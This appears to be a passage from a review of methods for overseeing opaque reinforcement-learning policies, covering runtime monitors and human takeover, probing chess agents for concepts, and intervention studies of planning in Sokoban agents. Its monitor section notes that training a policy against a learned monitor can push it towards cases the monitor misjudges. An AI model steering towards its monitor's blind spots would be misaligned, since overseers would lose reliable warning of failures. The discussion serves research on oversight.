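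The method can reveal fragile behaviour that the reward does not show. In a separate navigation game, Elashkin and Grumberg found a state where the agent moved forward but the region contained only two states, so almost any small change would have made it turn. It is less clear whether this matters in practice, because the search changes factors without checking that the resulting states can occur. The method also needs a policy that always gives the same action in the same state, and a sensible list of factors, which is hard to provide for camera images.

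STACHE can't show whether an action is right, but it describes the policy in terms people understand, such as where the passenger is, without using the network's internals. It is a borderline case of oversight without understanding, because an overseer who uses it still learns something about the policy.

### When a monitor hands over control

A runtime monitor watches a system in operation and intervenes when something seems wrong. Or gives the example of a warehouse robot moving at v = 1.2 metres per second. It takes τ = 0.25 seconds to react, brakes at b = 1.6 metres per second squared and needs a safety margin of m = 0.2 metres. Its stopping distance is therefore

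vτ + v²/(2b) + m = 0.3 + 0.45 + 0.2 = 0.95 metres.

If a pallet blocks the view and the robot can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear floor, the monitor should stop it or slow it down, however confident the policy is. But the monitor needs an accurate estimate of the clear distance. If it used an outdated map that showed an empty aisle, the same calculation would let the robot continue. The system would keep running normally on false information about its surroundings, which Or calls a silent failure.

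A monitor that stopped the robot all the time would catch every bad action, so Or proposes also measuring how often a monitor blocks valid actions and how often it intervenes before the robot is committed to an invalid one.

Something then has to take over. Stopping is often enough for a warehouse robot, but a drone in the wind needs a controller that can fly it to safety. If the backup is a person, either that person or the system has to decide when the person should step in. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 ways of checking robot behaviour, covers both options. In some systems, a person watches continuously and takes over when the policy seems about to make a mistake. Because this demands constant attention, other systems alert a person only when the robot is in an unfamiliar state or likely to fail, and some limit the number of alerts. An alert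 has to come early enough for the person to prevent the failure, but too many alerts would again demand constant attention.

Wan and colleagues regard human judgement as the closest available measure of whether a robot has done what people wanted. Researchers usually test automatic checkers against human judges and report how well the two agree, but they report the judges' own error rate much less often. Or's review largely excludes human factors, but it cites the official investigation of a 2018 crash involving an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona. The contributing factors listed in that investigation included inadequate measures against automation complacency, the loss of vigilance in people who supervise a machine. Having a person ready to take over is therefore a weak guarantee unless someone has measured how often that person reacts in time.

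Replacing the person with a learned monitor reduces human labour but adds another opaque component. Wan and colleagues also warn that a learned monitor may become less reliable if engineers train the policy against it, because training pushes the policy towards cases that the monitor misjudges. Unlike a fixed rule, such a monitor may need checking again after each round of training. Some monitors detect warning signs in the policy's internal features, so using them requires learning something about what the network represents.

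### An AI supervisor for a household robot

*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026), a report on the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, describes an attempt to automate both monitoring and takeover. In the challenge, simulated robots do household tasks and are scored from 0 to 1 on the share of goal conditions they meet. The main controller was a vision-language-action model, a robot policy that normally works from camera images and a written instruction. This one used a learned code for each task in place of the instruction. It was trained on human demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, but is just as opaque.

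OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol processed images from the robot's three cameras at one frame per second and kept notes on its progress. If the robot made no progress for some time, for instance because it kept failing to grasp an object, Sol wrote a description of how to recover. A second model, GPT-6 Astra, then controlled the robot for up to 900 actions before returning control to the policy. Astra could take over at most three times per attempt. At first, Sol reviewed only the previous 10 seconds, which was too short to recognise these failures, so the team extended the window to 30.

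On one task, two monitored runs scored 0.67, compared with 0.17 for the policy alone. But Astra never took over in one of those runs, so the policy can do well without help on some attempts. Larchenko and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't attribute the difference to the monitor. The system also scored zero on all eight attempts at two other tasks, attaching a camera to a tripod and making cabinet doors, even after the team had given Sol notes on the policy's earlier failures. The policy could not perform the precise final step, so handing control back to it after a recovery did not help. Sol also cost money when it had nothing to do, and the team left the whole system out of its entry.

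Letting Astra control the robot for the whole task worked much better. On 14 tasks, it scored an average of 0.639, against 0.108 for the policy. The comparison somewhat favors Astra, because the team chose tasks on which the policy was weak and, in many cases, Astra had already done better in trials. Astra had also practised each task beforehand. An attempt typically took about 17 times longer than real time and cost tens of dollars. The simulation paused while Astra was reasoning, but with a real robot, a falling cup would keep falling. The result shows that a more capable controller can replace a weak one, but this isn't supervision, because Astra did the whole task itself.

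### Which oversight tasks remain

These methods are best suited to monitoring. If engineers can describe a hazard, sense it reliably and provide a safe response, a shield or a stopping-distance check can prevent an accident without anyone knowing what the policy has learned. It will often act faster than a person reading an explanation could. Where there is no written rule for the hazard, or no safe way to stop, overseers still need some other warning that the policy is about to fail.

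The methods cover part of the approval task. An authority can approve a policy together with its shield, based on a stated rule and a model of the environment. This may be enough for a robot in a fenced-off area, but on a public road the list of hazards will be incomplete. Knowing what a policy responds to could help reviewers find missing hazards, although experts and adversarial testing can also identify them.

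Correction is the part of oversight that depends most on knowledge of the policy. Engineers can use counterexamples, maps of unsafe inputs and STACHE's regions to find where a policy goes wrong, then retrain it on those cases. But Go programs trained against known attacks still lost to new versions of them. To choose a better repair, engineers need to know whether the network fails to represent the relevant feature or represents it without acting on it, and they can't tell which from the policy's actions alone.

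## Which human concepts does a trained game agent represent?

To find out whether a network represents a concept, researchers usually train a linear probe on the network's activations without changing the network. If the probe can correctly predict from the activations whether the king is in check, even in positions it was not trained on, the network holds that information in a form that is easy to read. An engineer can use a probe to check whether a faulty agent is missing a concept.

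### How a linear probe works

To test for the concept of being in check, researchers first write a function that returns 1 if the player to move is in check and 0 otherwise. They use it to label a large set of positions, half of them with the king in check. They then run each position through the network and record one layer's activations as a list of numbers, O.

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and applies the sigmoid function σ, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The output is an estimate of how likely it is that the king is in check. Fitting the probe means finding the weights w and the constant b that make

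(σ(w·O + b) − P)² + λ(Σ|wᵢ| + |b|)

as small as possible on average, where P is the label of each position. If w·O + b comes to 2, for example, the sigmoid gives 0.88. The squared error is then about 0.014 if the king is in check and 0.77 if it is not.

The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes most weights to zero, so the probe must predict the concept from relatively few activations. Without it, a probe with thousands of activations as inputs could fit accidental patterns in the training positions.

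The last step is to test the probe on positions held back from the fitting. An output above 0.5 counts as "in check", and the score is

2 × accuracy − 1.

A probe with 95 per cent accuracy scores 0.9, and random guessing, which is right half the time, scores 0. The score is only meaningful if the test set is balanced. If 5 per cent of the positions were checks, a probe that always answered "no" would also score 0.9. For concepts that are quantities, such as how mobile a player's pieces are, researchers fit a linear regression instead and report r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average.

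McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, repeated this procedure for every layer and for versions of the network saved during training. Their "what–when–where plots" show when in training a concept becomes readable and in which layers. A rising score means that an observer who can only compute weighted sums can more easily extract information the position already contained. The longer preprint of the study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), illustrates this with an encrypted image, which contains as much information as the original but is much harder to understand.

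### Two agents on small boards

Hammersborg and Strümke probed their 4×5 and 6×6 chess agents for four concepts. No database of human games exists for such small boards, so they had versions of the agents from different stages of training play each other, adding some noise to the choice of moves for variety. They sampled a tenth of the positions at random, labelled them, and repeated this until they had 250,000 positive and 250,000 negative examples of each concept. They used a fifth of the examples as the test set and set λ to 0.01. As a check, they also trained probes on random labels, which scored about 0 in every layer, as expected.

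| Concept | 4×5 agent | 6×6 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Having more material | Readable early in training | Readable at the very start |
| Being able to capture the opponent's queen | Readable after about 30 rounds of training | Develops during training, mainly in the first layers |
| Checkmate available | Readable after about 50 rounds | Readable at the very start |
| Being in check | Weak throughout | Weak at first, then develops throughout training, mainly in the last layers |

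Hammersborg and Strümke have a plausible explanation for why the agent learns to represent material first on the smaller board. Early in training, when both sides move almost at random, the side with more pieces controls more squares and is more likely to deliver checkmate by chance. Material therefore predicts the winner long before the agent can use it skillfully.

The weak result for being in check is more surprising. Judging by its draws, the 4×5 agent plays about as well as possible, and a player in check has very few legal moves, so one would expect the network to represent check. Hammersborg and Strümke suspect that the ratio of legal to illegal moves on the smaller board is responsible, but they did not test this. The agent may also not need the concept. Its tree search follows the rules of the game, so a network that suggests illegal moves in check may do little harm. Or the network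 may represent check in a way that a sparse linear probe can't detect.

Whatever its cause, this result complicates the view that overseers should compare an agent's concepts with expert knowledge. An inspector who did so would find an apparent gap in an agent that plays perfectly. The gap would be a good reason to test more positions with the king in check, but not to reject the agent.

Such cases seem to be uncommon, at least in simpler tasks. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, trained agents on puzzles whose hidden state is known exactly. In one, the agent sees a series of 0s and 1s, chooses some of them itself, and earns a reward if the number of 1s is even at the end. To do well, it has to track whether the count so far is odd or even. Across many such puzzles, agents whose hidden state was unreadable mostly earned little reward, and high reward with an unreadable state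 was rare. In a puzzle about divisibility by three, five times as much training raised one type of agent from 51 to 95 per cent of the best achievable success rate, and the probe's lead over always guessing the most common state grew from 2 to 34 percentage points. But Allchin's agents had to remember something they could not see, whereas a chess agent sees the whole board before every move and can work out whether it is in check each time without storing the answer.

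### Readable before training

In the 6×6 agent, a probe could read two concepts even before training, when the network's weights were still random. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute this to the network's size and to its residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and so preserve information about the board even in an untrained network. Material is easy to explain, because a piece count is a weighted sum of the input, and a probe computes weighted sums. It is less obvious why an available checkmate should be readable.

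Part of the answer may be that a probe can read a lot from even a random network. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) explain in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe can read almost any reasonably smooth property of the input from a large enough random network. In a simulation, they scrambled pairs of numbers with 256 random cosine functions and passed the result through a small network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a probe could recover the original numbers almost perfectly, whether or not the network was trained.

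They then reversed the test and measured how much of the variation in the activations they could predict from the two numbers. With 1,024 units, they could predict about 20 per cent for the untrained network and 78 per cent for a trained one. Training with a penalty on large weights raised this to 99 per cent. The reverse test therefore let them distinguish networks that they could not distinguish with an ordinary probe. Kutluozen and colleagues applied it to simulations and vision models. It would probably be less informative in chess, where we expect any one concept to account for only a small share of a network's activity.

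A simpler precaution is to run the same probe on an untrained network and see how much training improves the probe's accuracy. McGrath and colleagues did this with AlphaZero, and also ran controls using the raw input and random labels. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) devised another control for an AlphaZero agent that plays Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite edges of the board. They rearranged the cells at random, using the same rearrangement for every board, which preserved the information but destroyed any pattern meaningful in Hex. Then they subtracted the probe's accuracy on the shuffled boards from its accuracy on the real ones. Without such a comparison, an overseer can infer almost nothing from a high probe score for material about what the 6×6 agent has learned.

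### Concepts in AlphaZero and Leela

AlphaZero is a much harder test than the minichess agents because it plays full-sized chess better than any human and was trained without human games. Its network has 20 main layers with 16,384 activations each. McGrath and colleagues took positions from 100,000 games in ChessBase, a large archive of human chess, and trained their probes on up to 100,000 positions per concept. They tested 116 concepts of their own, such as pins and forks, as well as the components of the evaluation function in Stockfish 8, an older version of a leading chess engine. Stockfish 8 scored positions with handwritten formulas, which provided human concepts in a form that a computer could calculate.

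For many concepts, scores were low in the raw input and the untrained network. They stayed low for about the first 32,000 of the million training steps, then rose quickly. They also increased from layer to layer, usually levelling off around the tenth. Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, which combines all its other concepts, reached an r² above 0.75. The low scores in the raw input and the untrained network are good evidence that training produced these representations. A second training run gave very similar plots.

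The timing also agrees with how AlphaZero played. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the study's authors, compared games between versions from different stages of training before seeing the other results. The version from step 32,000 won all 100 games against the one from step 16,000, and Kramnik attributed this to the older version's crude sense of material. The next version, from step 64,000, stood out for its understanding of king safety. McGrath and colleagues found the same order when they used human concepts to predict AlphaZero's value estimates. Material mattered early, and king safety and mobility became important later. After about 128,000 steps, the piece values they inferred from these estimates approached the ones that beginners learn.

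DeepMind has not released AlphaZero, so nobody outside can repeat the study on the same network. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2023) repeated part of it on Leela, whose developers have published a family of networks with AlphaZero's architecture. It tested 12 versions from different stages of training for nine concepts, one of them a control with random labels. The results showed a "striking similarity" to AlphaZero's, although the two projects' training steps do not correspond, so one can compare only the general pattern. Leela learned to represent being in check first, and threats to either queen soon afterwards. The weak result on the 4×5 board is therefore not typical of chess agents.

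According to McGrath and colleagues' preprint, some human concepts remained almost unreadable in AlphaZero throughout, and many of these involved pawns. The penalty on the probe's weights, which favors sparse probes, may partly explain this. Suppose a network marks a queen that can be captured by raising one activation at the queen's square. A probe needs a weight for every square to read this reliably. A sparse probe may keep only the squares where queens are captured most often and miss the rest, even though the network has all the information. This may affect pawn concepts more, because there are usually more pawns on the board than any other kind of piece.

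### When the definition is at fault

A person also has to define the concept a probe tests for, and the agent may have found a better one. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) examines the small neural network that newer versions of Stockfish use to evaluate positions. Stockfish 14.1 still contained the old hand-written evaluation, so the paper compares the two on 100,000 positions.

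Probes of the network's input and first hidden layer showed that every concept from the old evaluation was more readable after that layer than before it. The gain was more than fourfold for "winnable", which lowers the score in endgames that are hard to win, and almost nothing for "space", which measures secure squares in the centre. But the old concepts together explained less than half the variation in the network's evaluations, and the network matched the hand-written concept of king safety particularly poorly.

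Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network has found a different and more effective way to judge king safety. In positions where the two evaluations gave a clear advantage to opposite sides, the hand-written one often exaggerated the danger from a rook or queen that could attack the king immediately, and the network was more realistic. AlphaZero may have done something similar with threats. Stockfish's concept of threats became easier to read from AlphaZero at first during training, then harder as AlphaZero grew stronger.

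A probe's individual errors can show an overseer differences between programs that its r² alone would not. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where their probe's estimate of Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In all 12 of the extreme cases that were too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. They suggest that AlphaZero's network has to anticipate such captures because its search may stop halfway through an exchange, whereas Stockfish's search continues until the exchange is over.

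Even simple concepts need careful definitions. Hammersborg and Strümke's minichess paper describes the checkmate concept in one place as checkmate being available, and in another as the opponent being able to give mate in one move. These are very different situations for the player to move. They recommend defining each concept in code and using a simulator to produce examples, which works well in chess because the rules settle most questions. For concepts that involve judgement, the label is the opinion of whoever wrote the function, and a low score can mean either that the network lacks the concept or that its version of the concept differs from the label.

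A list of concepts can also be too short. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) tested a system that comments on chess moves using 21 concept probes for Leela. The researchers had a language model turn each comment into small programs, then scored how well these generalised. The probe-based comments scored 0.051, compared with 0.031 for a simple baseline and 0.296 for the researchers' own method, which finds recurring motifs and is not limited to the 21 concepts. A comment that could not be turned into a working program scored zero, so translation failures may account for some of the difference. Still, naming the most relevant of 21 concepts evidently explains little about a move.

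### What else a probe might be reading

A probe may also detect something correlated with the concept rather than the concept itself. If queens in the test positions were usually under attack when the board was open, a probe for threats to the queen could score well by measuring how open the board is. Testing on new positions won't reveal this error if the same correlation holds there.

*Concept backpropagation* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2023) proposes a way to check what a probe responds to. The method keeps the network and the probe fixed and searches for the smallest change to the input that makes the probe detect the concept. In a network that predicts house prices, maximising the number of bedrooms per person also increased the average number of rooms of any kind. The network had therefore not represented the two separately, although an ordinary probe result might suggest that it had.

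With the 6×6 chess agent, Hammersborg and Strümke searched for pieces to add or remove so that the probe would detect a threat to a queen. A second network discouraged illegal positions. The search usually produced such a threat, but it often changed unrelated pieces too. This could mean that the agent's concept is mixed up with other things, but they think it more likely that the search struggles because pieces can't change by small amounts. The chess result is therefore hard to interpret, and the method seems better suited to inputs that vary smoothly.

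### Describing single neurons

Probing tests whether a chosen concept is represented anywhere in a layer. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Huang and Zuo, 2025) instead examines single neurons, searching for the combination of concepts that best describes when each one is active.

The method starts with simple yes-or-no concepts written by hand, such as "the left leg touches the ground" for a simulated spacecraft. It then runs the network on 10,000 states and records the states in which each neuron has a positive activation. For each neuron, a search combines the concepts with "and", "or" and "not" into formulas with up to five parts, and keeps the formula that overlaps most with the neuron's activity. Overlap is the number of states where the formula is true and the neuron is active, divided by the number where at least one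 of these holds. If each covers 100 states and they share 80, the overlap is 80/120, or about 0.67.

In the spacecraft's network, one neuron was active when either leg touched the ground. Other neurons came from a network that had learned blackjack, in which a player takes another card ("hit") or stops ("stick"), trying to get close to 21 without going over. The weights show how much each active neuron adds to the network's estimate of each action's value.

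| Best description of the neuron | Overlap | Weight for "stick" | Weight for "hit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player has 17 to 21 | 0.92 | 0.371 | 0.157 |
| The dealer shows 7 to 10 | 0.89 | −0.195 | −0.083 |
| The player has 6 to 10 | 0.79 | −0.811 | −0.352 |

The first neuron favours sticking on a high total. The other two favour taking a card, because they lower the value of sticking more than the value of taking a card. These effects make sense in blackjack. They are also more specific evidence than a probe's score, because they connect a concept to a particular neuron and that neuron to the agent's actions.

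Jiang and colleagues checked their descriptions by changing the state. When they reduced the player's total from 20 to 14, the first neuron became inactive and the agent switched from sticking to hitting. They take this as evidence that the description captures the network's decision-making. The test confirms what the neuron responds to, but changing the total also changes the input to every other neuron, so we can't tell whether this one caused the switch. They also report no comparison with an untrained network, and some neurons may match a description well by chance because the formulas can have up to five parts.

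Blackjack is simple enough that overseeing an agent that plays it doesn't require this method. The state consists of the player's total, the dealer's card and whether the player has a usable ace. That makes at most 420 combinations, so one could print the agent's action for each. The spacecraft is a better test, but there the formulas quickly become hard to read. One neuron's description combines conditions on horizontal position, horizontal speed and angle in five parts. Jiang and colleagues also had to design the basic concepts by hand, so their method depends on human definitions, as a probe does.

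### Concepts that a linear probe misses

Hammersborg and Strümke acknowledge that a network need not represent its concepts linearly, but they expect deep networks to end up representing concepts as simply as possible. Othello-GPT, a language model trained on moves in the board game Othello, gives this some support but also shows how easily a linear probe can fail. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the first linear probes for the state of the board had high error rates, while non-linear ones got as low as 1.7 per cent. Later researchers succeeded with linear probes. Anyone who had relied only on the first linear probes would have wrongly concluded that the model had no readable representation of the board.

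A flexible enough probe can use the positions of the pieces to compute whether the king is in check, so its success reveals little about the network. McGrath and colleagues therefore kept their probes simple and accepted that they would miss some concepts.

The same uncertainty applies to deeper layers. In AlphaZero, some concepts were most readable in an early layer and less readable in later ones. The network may have used the information and discarded it, or converted it into a non-linear form. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline in a large transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. Probes recognised strategic concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy in early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in deep ones. The paper describes the deeper representations as "alien", which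 seems premature because a linear probe can't distinguish an alien representation from one that has shifted from describing the position to selecting a move.

Their other experiment is more relevant to robustness. In Chess960, the back-rank pieces start in random order, so memorised openings don't help, and the transformer plays much worse. When Lomasov and colleagues trained probes on standard positions and tested them on Chess960, accuracy fell from 84 to 72 per cent for knight outposts (well-supported knights in advanced positions) and from 77 to 73 per cent for control of the centre. The first drop is large enough to suggest that the network represents the concept differently in unfamiliar positions. The second could easily be noise, since there were only 40 Chess960 positions for each concept. Lomasov and colleagues also did not check whether the transformer played worst in the positions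 where the probes failed, which an overseer would need to know before treating a probe failure as a warning.

### Present but perhaps unused

A network can also represent a concept without using it, as may be the case with material in the minichess agents. The same may be true of AlphaZero and Stockfish's "imbalance" concept, which rewards certain combinations of pieces, such as a pair of bishops. Imbalance was readable in AlphaZero's early layers but not in the last one, and it contributed almost nothing when McGrath and colleagues used human concepts to predict AlphaZero's evaluations. The network may use imbalance in some intermediate step, but it does not seem to use it directly to judge positions.

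To test whether an agent uses a concept, researchers can set up positions that only a player who applies the concept will win. Lovering and colleagues built 100 such boards for each of several patterns in Hex. The simplest pattern is the bridge, in which two stones can be linked in two ways, so if the opponent blocks one, the player can complete the other. By the end of training, the agent could use all the patterns that help a player connect stones. It passed these tests earlier in training with search than with its network alone, which suggests that it first found the right replies by looking ahead and that the network then learned them from the results. However, Lovering and colleagues did not test whether the agent made mistakes on the boards where a probe failed to find the pattern.

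*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* calculates how the moves favoured by each layer of Leela would change Stockfish's concept values, rather than probing the layers for concepts. If a layer favours moves that make the king safer, for example, the method records a preference for king safety, whether or not a probe can read that concept from the layer. This is closer to measuring what the agent does, but the layer could favour those moves for some other reason. To establish that a represented concept influences the choice of move, researchers have to change the concept inside the network and see whether the move changes.

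## Does the agent act on the concepts it represents?

If a driving policy represents rain but brakes the same way in all weather, a probe for rain will still score well. An overseer who relies on that score will wrongly expect the car to adjust its braking for wet roads.

An intervention tests whether the agent acts on a concept it represents. Researchers keep the input the same, change the network's activations so that they encode a different value of the concept, and let the network finish its computation. If the agent acts on the concept, its action should change in the way the new value implies.

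A trained probe also supplies the edit. Its weights w define a direction among the activations O, and the score w·O measures how strongly the concept is present. Adding w to the activations gives

w·(O + w) = w·O + ‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, so the score always rises. The probe will therefore respond to a large enough edit of this kind, but the action changes only if the rest of the network uses the same information.

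If editing a concept's representation changes the agent's action, that alone doesn't show that the agent uses the concept, because almost any large disturbance can make a network behave differently. Researchers need to predict the new action in advance and compare their edit with random edits of a similar size. A failed edit doesn't show that the agent ignores the concept either, because the network may keep a second copy of the information elsewhere, or the probe may have picked up something that merely accompanies the concept.

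### Reading a plan in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can stop the player from solving the level many moves later. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays on an 8×8 grid with four boxes and four targets. Unlike AlphaZero, the agent has no tree search and no built-in model of what its moves will do.

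Bush and colleagues trained the agent on 250 million steps of play. Its network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, carrying its results over between passes and between moves. Each layer keeps 32 activations for every square of the grid, so researchers can look up what the network stores about a particular square.

For each square, the researchers probed for two concepts, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which a box will next leave it. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. Both depend on the agent's later choices, so the researchers could label a square only after the agent had finished the level.

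The main probes had 160 weights and read only the 32 activations of the square in question. For comparison, Bush and colleagues trained baseline probes that saw the contents of the board instead of the activations. Since the right answer for most squares is "never", they did not judge the probes by accuracy. They used the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of "up" predictions that are right) with recall R (the share of true "up" squares that the probe finds):

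F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

For box pushes, the probes of the second layer scored 0.91 to 0.93 in the four directions. The baseline scored 0 in three directions and 0.31 in the fourth, but it is a weak comparison because the contents of one square reveal almost nothing about where a box will go. When both kinds of probe could also read the eight surrounding squares, the baseline scored 0.40 to 0.42, and the probes of the agent's activations scored 0.93 to 0.94. The agent's network has evidently done most of the computation needed to find a route by the time the probe reads its activations.

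The agent seems to plan with something more like a map with arrows on it than a stored list of future actions, such as "left, left, up". Bush and colleagues rejected the list idea because probes for the action one to ten steps ahead did only a little better than their baseline, even though the probes had 10,240 weights and took a whole layer as input.

Running the probes after every round of computation shows how the arrows develop. In one level, they first led a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have blocked the agent's way to another box. Over the next few rounds, they switched to a longer route that left the corridor open. In other levels, the arrows first led two boxes to the same target, then changed for one of them. The plan adapted when the researchers added a wall across a planned route, but it sometimes stayed the same when they removed a wall to open a shorter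 one. These examples were selected from levels designed to make the plans easy to see. A more systematic test used 1,000 episodes in which the agent had to stand still for the first five steps. During those steps, the decoded plan became steadily better at predicting what the agent went on to do.

### Overwriting the plan

To test whether the agent follows these arrows, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In 25 levels the agent had to choose a route for itself, and in another 25 it had to choose one for a box. They used each level in eight orientations. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's "never" direction to the activations along the short route, and the appropriate arrow at the start of the long one. They repeated the edits as the agent moved, and counted a success only if it solved the level by the long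 route.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe's directions | Agent's route, random directions | Box's route, probe's directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits sent the agent the long way round in about 30 per cent of levels, and the rate varied enormously from one set of random directions to another. The 56 per cent in the first layer is therefore not strong evidence. The results for the agent's own route, and for boxes in the third layer, are much harder to attribute to disturbance alone.

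Edits can also improve play. In another 200 levels, a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target lie at the far end. The agent failed all of these levels because it pushed the first box straight onto the target, which blocked the corridor. When the researchers marked the target as a square the agent would step onto, or marked the box for a push out of the way, the agent solved levels it had failed. In the second layer, however, editing only the box's direction did no better than a random edit. The researchers also had to know the solution themselves, so this method corrects one decision rather than the policy.

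### When a readable concept has little effect

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, carried out a stricter test on a network of the same design, which they had trained for about eight times as long. They objected that most of Bush and colleagues' handmade levels do not require long-term planning, and took their own test positions from a standard set of hard levels. Their edit makes the smallest change that raises a concept's score to a chosen value α:

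O′ = O + w · max(0, α − w·O)/‖w‖².

If the score is already at least α, nothing changes. They then counted how often the agent's next action changed as intended.

| Concept | Probe's F1 score | Edits that worked, on average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
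| Which box the agent will push next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

To get the best-case figures, the researchers tried all three alternative directions for each box and counted a success if any worked. They introduced this lenient measure because the agent rarely followed an edit that would have trapped a box against a wall.

The probe for which box the agent will push next is reasonably accurate, but changing this concept almost never changed the agent's action. An overseer who saw only the first column would conclude that the agent chooses a box and then acts on that choice. The agent may still use the concept, because the edits covered only the square where the agent, box or target stood at that moment, and the rest of the stored plan still conflicted with them. When the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better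 plan and followed it.

Edits to the agent's representation of its own direction succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time in Bush and colleagues' study, but only 7 per cent of the time in the 2024 study. Bush and colleagues repeatedly edited a whole route in simple levels, while the 2024 study tried to change single steps in hard ones. Whether an agent "uses" a concept can therefore be answered only for a particular kind of edit and a particular set of situations, and an overseer would need to know both.

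### How the network builds its plan

A probe combines many activations, some of which may be irrelevant. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the network from the 2024 study by hand instead of using probes. The network has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square.

| What the channel holds | Number of channels |
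|---|---|
| Squares from which a box will move in one direction | 20 |
| Squares from which the agent will move in one direction | 10 |
| A mixture of several directions | 29 |
| The agent's next action | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| Nothing the researchers could identify | 21 |

The first three groups make up 59 "path channels", which together store the plan. If a channel for "box moves right" is strongly active at some square, a box that reaches that square will probably go right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later steps, so the network can store two different pushes that start from the same square at different times.

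The researchers then looked at what connects these channels, namely small grids of weights called kernels, which compute each square's new value from the old values around it. Planning works roughly like this:

1. Kernels that read the image activate path channels beside the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Other kernels extend each piece of path by a square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Extending a path in a straight line has more weight than turning a corner, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue.
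3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The extension kernels carry these back along the path, which cancels it and lets an alternative grow.
4. If two directions compete at the same square, each weakens the other until the stronger one wins.

Suppose a box stands in column 2 of an open row and a target in column 5. The network activates "right" in column 2, where the box is, and in column 4, next to the target. The route then extends from both ends and joins in column 3, making three pushes in all.

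Interventions support several parts of this account. When the researchers erased what the 59 path channels stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. It fell by 10.5 per cent when they did this to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3 per cent when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels. Editing the box channels changed the agent's action as intended in 86.3 per cent of cases. The figure for the agent's own movements was 53.2 per cent, compared with 20.7 per cent using the earlier probe, so the earlier failure was partly due to the probe rather than the agent. The researchers also tested the pruning in step 3 by turning negative values at obstacles into positive ones. This stopped the network from abandoning the blocked path in 85.1 per cent of cases for the long-term channels, but only 48.9 per cent for the short-term channels.

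This is an unusually complete description of a trained agent, and the same main structures appeared in four more networks trained from different random starting points. But 21 channels have no label, and many labelled ones match their description only loosely. When the researchers predicted each channel's activations from the board and the agent's future moves, the correlation was 0.66 for box channels and 0.48 for those that mix directions. They regard these figures as lower bounds because their method was simple.

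Some behaviour also remains unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to another and comes back, and the account does not cover how it decides to switch. Moving an obstacle or the agent by a single square can also change which plan the agent follows, with no benefit to its play. An overseer would particularly want to understand this sensitivity, because it means a policy may behave well in one situation and worse in another that looks almost the same.

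Researchers don't fully agree on whether the process counts as search. Bush and colleagues describe it as a search from both ends at once. The 2024 study found no sign that the network evaluates complete plans and picks the best, but reported this negative result with low confidence. Based on the weights, the process appears to be something in between, since pieces of path compete, but mostly through how soon and how strongly they connect.

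### Running the agent on larger puzzles

In their 2024 Sokoban study, Taufeeque and colleagues also used probes to replace part of the network, so that the agent could play on grids of other sizes. The agent had trained on 10×10 grids, including the border walls. Most of its network can process a grid of any size, but the final layers, which turn the activations into a move, accept only the original size. The researchers replaced those layers with probes that read the next action at every square, then combined the results into one move. On ordinary levels of medium difficulty, this replacement agreed with the original output 77.9 per cent of the time.

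On a collection of levels made by other people, the modified agent solved 64 of the 484 that were larger than 10 squares in both dimensions, 38 of the 203 that were larger in only one, and 221 of the 486 that fitted the original grid. The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area of those in training. Its 13 per cent success rate on levels larger in both dimensions is low, but the original agent could not have played them at all.

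The researchers then tested the agent's limits on simple levels made of one long corridor that zigzags across the grid. The agent solved every size up to 15×15 and failed from 16×16 onwards, however much time it had to compute before moving. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) found that it fails because activations in the path channels fade as a plan gets longer. On a large grid, the plan disappears before its two ends meet.

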